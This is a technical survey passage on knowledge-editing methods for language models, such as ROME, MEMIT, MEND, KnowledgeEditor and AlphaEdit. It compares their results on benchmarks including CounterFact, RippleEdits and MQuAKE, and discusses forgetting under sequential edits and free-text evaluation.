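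ROME changes a single matrix, and the whole update is the outer product of two vectors, so its rank is exactly one. It still inserts short answers reliably in models with up to 6 billion weights. MEND's explanation for KnowledgeEditor's failures was a rank-1 constraint, but ROME's results make it unlikely that low rank is what stopped KnowledgeEditor on large models, at least where the answers were short.

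ROME takes about two seconds to make an edit on GPT-2 XL. KnowledgeEditor and MEND take about a tenth of a second, but they must first be trained for hours or days.

### What CounterFact added

The original KnowledgeEditor tests used new answers that the model already ranked highly, and checked for damage on randomly chosen questions. CounterFact is harder on both counts. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false statement to insert, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the false answer usually starts out less probable than the true one. The record also includes two rewordings of the statement and ten "neighbourhood" questions about other subjects that share the true answer. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because the model represents them similarly to the edited one, which makes an edit more likely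 to change the answers about them too.

The scoring compares the probabilities of the new answer and the true one. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable, and the paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. In one respect this test is easier than the zsRE test, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the true one and need not be the model's top choice.

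These are the results on GPT-2 XL, in percent except for the overall score:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor, retrained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
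| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, retrained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The standard versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND were trained on Wikitext passages. KnowledgeEditor did worse than plain fine-tuning on every measure, but it still changed most of the answers. On average, the new answer was 33.9 percentage points more probable than the true one. By contrast, the MEND team reported that KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely on the larger GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

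Retraining on CounterFact made KnowledgeEditor nearly perfect on the edits and their rewordings, and ruined its overall score. The harmonic mean is

3 / (1/99.9 + 1/95.8 + 1/6.9) = 3 / (0.0100 + 0.0104 + 0.1449) = 18.1.

The ordinary average would be 67.5. The last fraction dominates the sum, so even perfect scores on the other two measures would give only 18.2. By this measure, the retrained editor is worse than no edit, which scores 30.5. The low score reflects real damage, since the false answer beat the true one for 93% of the similar subjects, compared with 22% before editing.

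The standard version did the same kind of damage when Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Asked to continue a sentence about Curie's collaborators, the edited model soon began repeating the word "medicine". With a different prompt, it still described Curie as the discoverer of polonium-210. It also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. The unedited model had wrongly called Millikan an astronomer. ROME's edit did not change that answer, and the model it produced described Curie as a medical researcher.

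KnowledgeEditor did much better on zsRE. A version trained on that dataset gave the new answer 92.4% of the time, and 90.0% of the time on rewordings, where it beat ROME. This test did require the new answer to be the model's top choice. The edited model, GPT-2 XL, is about eleven times the size of BART-base, so the method does not fail on every model much larger than the ones De Cao and colleagues used. Its failure on T5-XL, which is about twice the size of GPT-2 XL, may be due more to the training set-up than to size.

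The zsRE test did not expose the damage to similar subjects. All seven methods, including ROME, scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on its unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues concluded that random questions are not a sensitive measure of damage.

### How fair the comparison was

De Cao and colleagues' code does not work with GPT-2, so Meng and colleagues used the MEND team's re-implementation. They trained KnowledgeEditor with its default settings on 10,000 records, but for fine-tuning they searched for the best layer and weight limit on a sample of CounterFact. They also left KnowledgeEditor's scaling factor, which controls the size of each weight change, at 1. A smaller value might have reduced the damage while also lowering the retrained version's 99.9% efficacy somewhat.

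The defaults probably also restricted KnowledgeEditor to MLP matrices in the last few blocks, as in the MEND comparison, whereas causal tracing points to the middle layers. In the late layers, the model's representations at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Louvre is in" may be similar, since it is about to output "Paris" for both. An edit there could easily affect both prompts.

The training data may matter even more. Meng and colleagues do not report whether the inputs for KnowledgeEditor's KL term included questions about similar subjects. Kevin Meng keeps a copy of the code that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues released as *MEND*. By default, it takes these inputs from Natural Questions, a set of questions, or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The instructions describe no settings for CounterFact.

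If those defaults applied, the editor was trained to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome but was never penalised for moving the Louvre as well. Making "Rome" more likely for any landmark would satisfy the edit and its rewordings, and would hardly change predictions on random text. MEND's results support this explanation, because retraining it on the same records cut its neighbourhood score from 37.9 to 5.5 even though its architecture is quite different. An obvious test would be to retrain both editors with similar subjects in the KL term, much as the SLAG study had done with facts about the same subject.

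ROME had no examples of similar subjects either, since it trains no editor, so its advantage holds for anyone without them. But the test also suits ROME, because neighbourhood questions change the subject and keep the relation, and ROME's key depends only on the subject. Its edits are more likely to disturb other facts about the same subject, which the neighbourhood score does not measure. For instance, after ROME inserted the claim that Microsoft developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

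### MEMIT and thousands of edits

ROME's formula inserts one pair at a time. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for many at once. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the new values in M₁, then computes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁.

R is the gap between the wanted values and those the old matrix W₀ returns. C₀ is a summary of ordinary keys, like ROME's C, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect what the matrix already stores.

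ROME requires the new value exactly, but MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. With the numbers from the earlier example, its formula would raise the output by about 2.8 instead of 5. Other layers then make up part of the shortfall. On GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in order. It first finds the vector that each subject should have after layer 8. It then tries to make up a sixth of the difference from the current vector at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on. After each edit, it runs the model again to measure the remaining difference.

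In one test, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J. All three measures below require the right answer to be the model's top choice, and specificity is accuracy on unrelated questions:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
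| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

ROME's edits destroyed almost all of the model's other answers. MEND left the model slightly less accurate on the edited facts than before. The team used a MEND editor from the ROME experiments, which tested single edits. MEND might have done better if trained on large batches, though in the MEND paper's own tests its success dropped with far fewer edits.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on similar subjects. Fine-tuning had a higher efficacy, 99.4%, but the edited model could no longer write normal text. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, roughly what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. With ten edits or fewer, ROME did well and generalized better than MEMIT, probably because it inserts each value exactly.

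Meng and colleagues did not test KnowledgeEditor in these experiments and used MEND to represent trained editors. The 10,000-edit results are strong evidence for MEMIT.

### The dispute over location

Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that they had found where GPT stores facts. ROME worked best at the subject's last token, and its edits carried over to rewordings best around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Editing late attention layers made the model repeat the new statement but not apply it to rewordings. MEMIT also did considerably worse when editing late MLP layers or attention.

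Those results are averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit for each fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but this made no difference to the success of the edits. At layer 6, near ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

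The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer.

But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and with MEMIT and fine-tuning as well as ROME. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the task used a noisy subject name, as tracing does. Tests with GPT-2 XL, zsRE and another way of locating facts gave similar results.

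Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in another. If so, a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the old fact, or even that the edit removed that fact. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the tracing evidence comes from restoring ten layers at a time, while ROME edits only one.

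The ROME team partly anticipated this. In an early version of their paper, they proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why the exact layer matters so little, but not why edits also work well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, but conclude that where a model carries a fact and where best to change it are different questions.

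Later work still uses the location of facts as a guide. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025) fine-tunes only the neurons that contribute most to a fact, and reports better generalization and specificity than earlier fine-tuning methods. It also adds training examples meant to protect other facts, so the overall improvement does not show how much the choice of neurons contributed.

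The same distinction applies to KnowledgeEditor's tendency to edit attention weights in BART and to MEND's better results on MLP matrices, which are evidence about editing, not about storage. Hase and colleagues compared MLP layers only with one another, so their findings don't weaken the practical case for editing MLPs over attention. The traces don't rule out intervening on attention either, since restoring it at the end of the prompt recovered slightly more of the right answer than restoring the MLP layers at the subject. But all of these traces come from GPT-style models, which process text in one direction. BART has a separate encoder that processes text in both directions, so facts may take a different route through it.

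## Tests of implied facts, many edits and free text

Suppose someone edits a language model so that it names Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as the prime minister of the United Kingdom. Most of the scores so far would measure whether the model gives the new name, whether it also does so when the question is reworded, and whether its other answers stay the same. A model can pass all these checks and still name Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. The edit might also disappear after a few hundred more edits, or the model might write the right name and then add something false. Later studies tested for all of these problems, but only one of those studies included KnowledgeEditor.

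### KnowledgeEditor against the other families

In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared ten methods on T5-XL and GPT-J. De Cao and colleagues' KnowledgeEditor code does not support GPT-J, so Yao's team used the MEND team's re-implementation with its default settings and trained one version for each dataset. They also tested IKE, an in-context method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with 32 worked examples.

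These are the GPT-J results, in percent:

| Method | zsRE success | zsRE rewordings | zsRE other answers kept | CounterFact success | CounterFact rewordings | CounterFact other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 6.60 | 7.80 | 94.18 | 13.40 | 11.00 | 94.38 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
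| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 99.61 | 72.67 | 35.57 |

On T5-XL, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 3% of zsRE edits and 1% of CounterFact edits, while SERAC scored over 98% on every measure. KnowledgeEditor's high scores for keeping other answers mean little, because an editor that did nothing would score 100% on that measure.

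These results are close to the MEND team's, but they come from the same code, so they are not independent confirmation. They are very different from the ROME team's results with that code. On GPT-2 XL, KnowledgeEditor retrained on CounterFact made nearly every edit but spoiled most answers about similar subjects. On GPT-J, it hardly changed anything. The two studies scored edits differently, but that can't explain such a large difference in damage. It looks more as if the editor's training went wrong in different ways on different models. MEND, also a hyper-network, had 98% success on zsRE, so hyper-networks can edit a model of this size.

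KnowledgeEditor was at least fast once trained, making ten edits to GPT-J in about 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for MEND and well over two minutes for ROME.

Yao and colleagues then added a test of portability, meaning whether an edit carries over to related questions. These questions replace the subject's name with an alias, reverse the original question, or require one further step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say he spent his student years in Ann Arbor, not Dublin. On the questions with a further step, GPT-J scored 55.38% with IKE, 52.74% with MEMIT and 50.91% with ROME, but only 11.34% with MEND and 5.53% with SERAC. With IKE, it also answered 92.96% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with 46.42% with ROME, 1.30% with SERAC and none with MEND.

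SERAC had done much better on implied questions in its own paper's tests, for which it had trained on similar examples. The portability test did not include KnowledgeEditor, but so few of its edits succeeded that there would have been little to carry over to implied facts.

### Facts that follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made a more detailed test of this kind, called RippleEdits. It has six criteria, five of which apply to the prime minister edit:

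| Criterion | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country's government does Rishi Sunak lead? | Becomes the United Kingdom |
| Composition with facts about the new answer | Who is married to the UK's prime minister? | Changes from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Who leads the government of the country where Big Ben stands? | Becomes Rishi Sunak |
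| Subject aliasing | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Becomes Rishi Sunak |
| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the UK? | Stays London |

The sixth criterion, preservation, applies when a question has several right answers. For example, adding a new sibling for the singer Prince should not remove Tyka Nelson from the model's answers.

The edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and some of these methods on GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 billion). They counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits or missing knowledge are unlikely to explain wrong answers. Average accuracy still ranged from only 38% to 66%.

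On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on both kinds of composition. MEND scored higher on logical generalization, at 39.1%, but only 17.0% and 13.6% on composition. All three methods scored under 40% on relation specificity, so most of the tested facts about the edited subject were lost. KnowledgeEditor had a similar problem in the SLAG study.

Aliases were the exception, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Yao and colleagues had found only 37.42% for ROME on GPT-J. The results probably differ in part because RippleEdits uses an alias only if the model could already answer the question with it.

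The prime minister edit would probably be among the harder ones, because the UK is a popular subject with many facts attached. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. In a sample of ROME's failures on GPT-2, only 27% were old answers, while 31% were non-answers such as "unknown" and 42% were wrong or unrelated text.

A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact did better than any method that changed the weights. It beat ROME by over 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to find the other facts an edit should change. It aims in particular at logical generalization, which it describes as the hardest category.

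In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues used questions that require two to four facts in a row, including the one about the prime minister's spouse. The main test inserts false facts, up to four for each question. Before editing, GPT-J knew every fact that the edits left unchanged. The results for GPT-J, in percent, are:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
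|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall all the separate facts for 91.3% of the questions but combine them for only 7.0%. Similarly, when ROME and MEMIT were tested on real changes, such as new heads of government, they made every edit successfully, but the edited models answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised this to 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT. MEND did best with written reasoning, at 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model on the old answers.

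Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences outside the model and, unlike SERAC, needs no training. To find the British prime minister's spouse, the model first generates the sub-question "Who is the British prime minister?" and answers it from its weights with "Boris Johnson". MeLLo then retrieves the closest stored edit, which names Sunak. The model checks whether the two answers conflict and, because they do, uses the stored one. It then generates the next sub-question, which is who is married to Sunak.

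With the edits for one question at a time, MeLLo scored 38.9% on GPT-J, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. With the edits for all 3,000 questions at once, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT and 6.1% for MEND. On GPT-3.5, a stronger model, MeLLo scored 30.9% with the edits for all 3,000 questions, and 85.5% with 1,868 real updates in memory.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits for some of the original 3,000 questions changed the right answers to others, which made 998 of the expected answers wrong. This affects tests that combine edits from different questions, but not tests of one question at a time. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, and the figures here are from the corrected version.

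Neither benchmark tested KnowledgeEditor, but both are relevant to its definition of success, which covers the edited question and its rewordings. The one direct test of implied statements, in the SLAG study, found no clear difference between KnowledgeEditor and fine-tuning.

### Hundreds of edits to the same model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another. They ran ROME on four sets of 1,000 edits, with MEND and fine-tuning as baselines, and MEMIT on 2,000 edits to GPT-J. They tested each new edit, retested earlier ones, and gave the models ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

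At first, ROME kept making nearly every new edit, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the tasks. At some point between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model broke down, losing most of its earlier edits, failing the tasks and no longer taking new edits. MEMIT lasted until about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and lost about a third as many facts as ROME. MEND's edits disappeared almost at once.

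With ROME, a single edit could cause the breakdown. Gupta and colleagues applied each edit that had triggered it to a fresh model, and that model broke too. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, an edit that broke the model late in a series was harmless on its own, so the damage must have built up over the series.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to prevent this damage. Unlike MEMIT, it permits only changes that leave the old outputs alone. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that Pk = 0 for the keys k that ordinary text produces. For those keys,

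(W + ΔP)k = Wk.

The directions that P keeps are called the null space of the old keys. For example, if every ordinary key were a multiple of (1, 0), AlphaEdit could change only the second column of W. Adding 5 to an entry in that column would raise one output for the new key (1, 1) by 5 and leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged. Real keys use almost every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as free to change, and the protection is only approximate.

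In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (September 2026), Anand tested AlphaEdit, MEMIT and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. After 1,000 edits, three of the five pairings of model and method had fallen to about chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 27.5%, MEMIT on Mistral 24.3% and an aggressive version of LoRA on Mistral 21.3%. MEMIT on Qwen scored 60.5%, close to the unedited model's 62.75%.

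Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the standard check on similar subjects showed nothing unusual. These scores only compare two candidate answers, which even a badly damaged model can rank correctly. Anand estimated the statistics on ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have hurt AlphaEdit and MEMIT. But MEMIT held up on Qwen with the same reduction.

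A gentler version of LoRA left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged but still reduced accuracy on questions about facts that nobody had edited. Anand gave the models retrieved documents with these questions, some of them outdated or misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the gentler LoRA edits, 45.4% after MEMIT and 2.9% after AlphaEdit.

None of these experiments included KnowledgeEditor or the newer hyper-networks that try to solve the same problem. MEND simply adds up the weight changes for a batch, so they can interfere with each other, but MALMEN (2023) combines them by least squares. It puts the inputs for all the edits side by side in a matrix U, and the output changes that the hyper-network wants for them in D. The combined change is

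S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where λ limits the size of the change. This has the same form as MEMIT's formula, but a trained network supplies D. RLEdit (2025) deals with edits made one after another. It uses reinforcement learning to train the hyper-network on whole series, so the network learns to edit weights that earlier edits have already changed. The SLAG study had found that training on a series helped KnowledgeEditor's architecture too.

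These successors suggest that some of the failures came from how early hyper-networks combined edits and what they trained on. They offer less support for KnowledgeEditor's design, because both build on MEND's gradient inputs instead of an LSTM that reads the edit as text.

### Letting the model write the whole answer

Many editing tests score answers by teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer together, and the model predicts every token of the answer in one pass. It predicts the second token from the correct first token, even if it would have written a different one. Suppose the correct answer is "Rishi Sunak", but an edited model would answer "Boris Johnson". Under teacher forcing, it gets "Rishi" wrong but may well predict "Sunak" after being given "Rishi". If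 it does, and each name is one token, it scores 50% for an answer it would not have given. Teacher forcing makes no difference on FEVER, where the answer is a single label.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this scoring with a more realistic test. They took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. In the realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes its own answer until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the result. For questions that Llama-2 had got wrong before editing, the success rates, in percent, were:

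| Method | Usual scoring, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |

GRACE and WISE keep edits in added modules. Single edits averaged 38.5% in the realistic test, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. Scores on zsRE and CounterFact also fell sharply, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

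Teacher forcing explains only part of the drop. On Llama-3, letting ROME's edited model generate each word from its own previous output lowered its score from 93.0% to 85.1% when the prompt included instructions. Letting it end its own answer, instead of cutting the answer off at the length of the correct one, lowered its score from 78.3% to 55.6% under the language-model judge. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something false. One gave the correct answer, "April 1st", followed by the claim that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Someone who needs only a short answer might still count that edit as a success.

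Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, so a known inconsistency in its original code can't explain its collapse after 1,000 edits. Fine-tuning kept the most edits, but Llama-2 afterwards answered only 7.2% of unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT did best with all its edits in one batch, but in the batch tests on Llama-3, no method reached 30% at 1,000 edits. Yang and colleagues list KnowledgeEditor and MALMEN among the trained editors but test only MEND.

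The difference in scoring may also explain why ROME scored over 50% on Yao and colleagues' questions that require a further reasoning step but 7.4% on MQuAKE. Yang and colleagues cite Yao's study as an example of teacher-forced scoring, while MQuAKE has the model write its answers.

Results also depend on the format of the test. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with zsRE questions, then asked it to complete a sentence about the same fact. About 70% of the successful edits failed this test. After an edit that gave Martha Neumark's date of birth as 1904, the model answered the question correctly but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. KnowledgeEditor's zsRE tests used only questions, including the paraphrases, so its scores don't show whether its edits would carry over to ordinary text.

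*EtCon* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, tries to close this gap with a second stage of training. The first stage fine-tunes selected MLP layers on the model's own reasoning followed by the new answer, and limits how far each edit can shift the model's probabilities. In the second stage, called consolidation, the model writes several complete answers to each edited question, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. The score rewards correct answers, consistent reasoning and stopping without extra text, which the edited models in the previous study often failed to do.

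After 1,000 edits in a row to Qwen2.5-7B, EtCon succeeded on 69.4% of zsRE edits in free text. AlphaEdit came second with 15.9%, and it scored zero on CounterFact, which fits its collapse on the same model in Anand's study. Consolidation also helped other methods. On Llama-3, it raised AlphaEdit's success on zsRE from 18.7% to 50.4% and fine-tuning's from 16.6% to 62.9%. It raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so it seems to bring out facts that the first stage has already inserted. Consolidation did not repair damage to other answers, as AlphaEdit's score on unrelated questions fell from 6.3% to 5.4%. It also requires another round of training on all the edited facts, which loses much of the speed that made editing attractive.

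Models that write out their reasoning before answering can fail in further ways. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, tested six methods on Vision-R1, a reasoning model that also takes images. After a single edit by fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs kept the required format of reasoning followed by an answer. With GRACE, 0.5% did. IKE, which changes only the prompt, preserved the format in 85.5% of outputs, but the model's reasoning could still reject the new fact. In one example, which was scored as a near-perfect success under teacher forcing, the model was shown a photograph of a university library in Mexico and told that it was Brasenose College, Oxford, but it recognized the real building and answered accordingly.

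On questions with a different photograph of the subject, IKE succeeded 57.2% of the time when the image fitted the new fact, but only 10.8% when the image contradicted the new fact. Huang and colleagues count a correct answer as a success only if the written reasoning relies on the new fact. Their method, CRANE, retrieves stored edits and trains the model to decide when to follow them. It reached 96.9% on the contradictory images without changing any weights for individual edits. The comparison did not include KnowledgeEditor, ROME or MEMIT, and a conflict with a photograph is a harder test than a text-only model would face with the prime minister edit.
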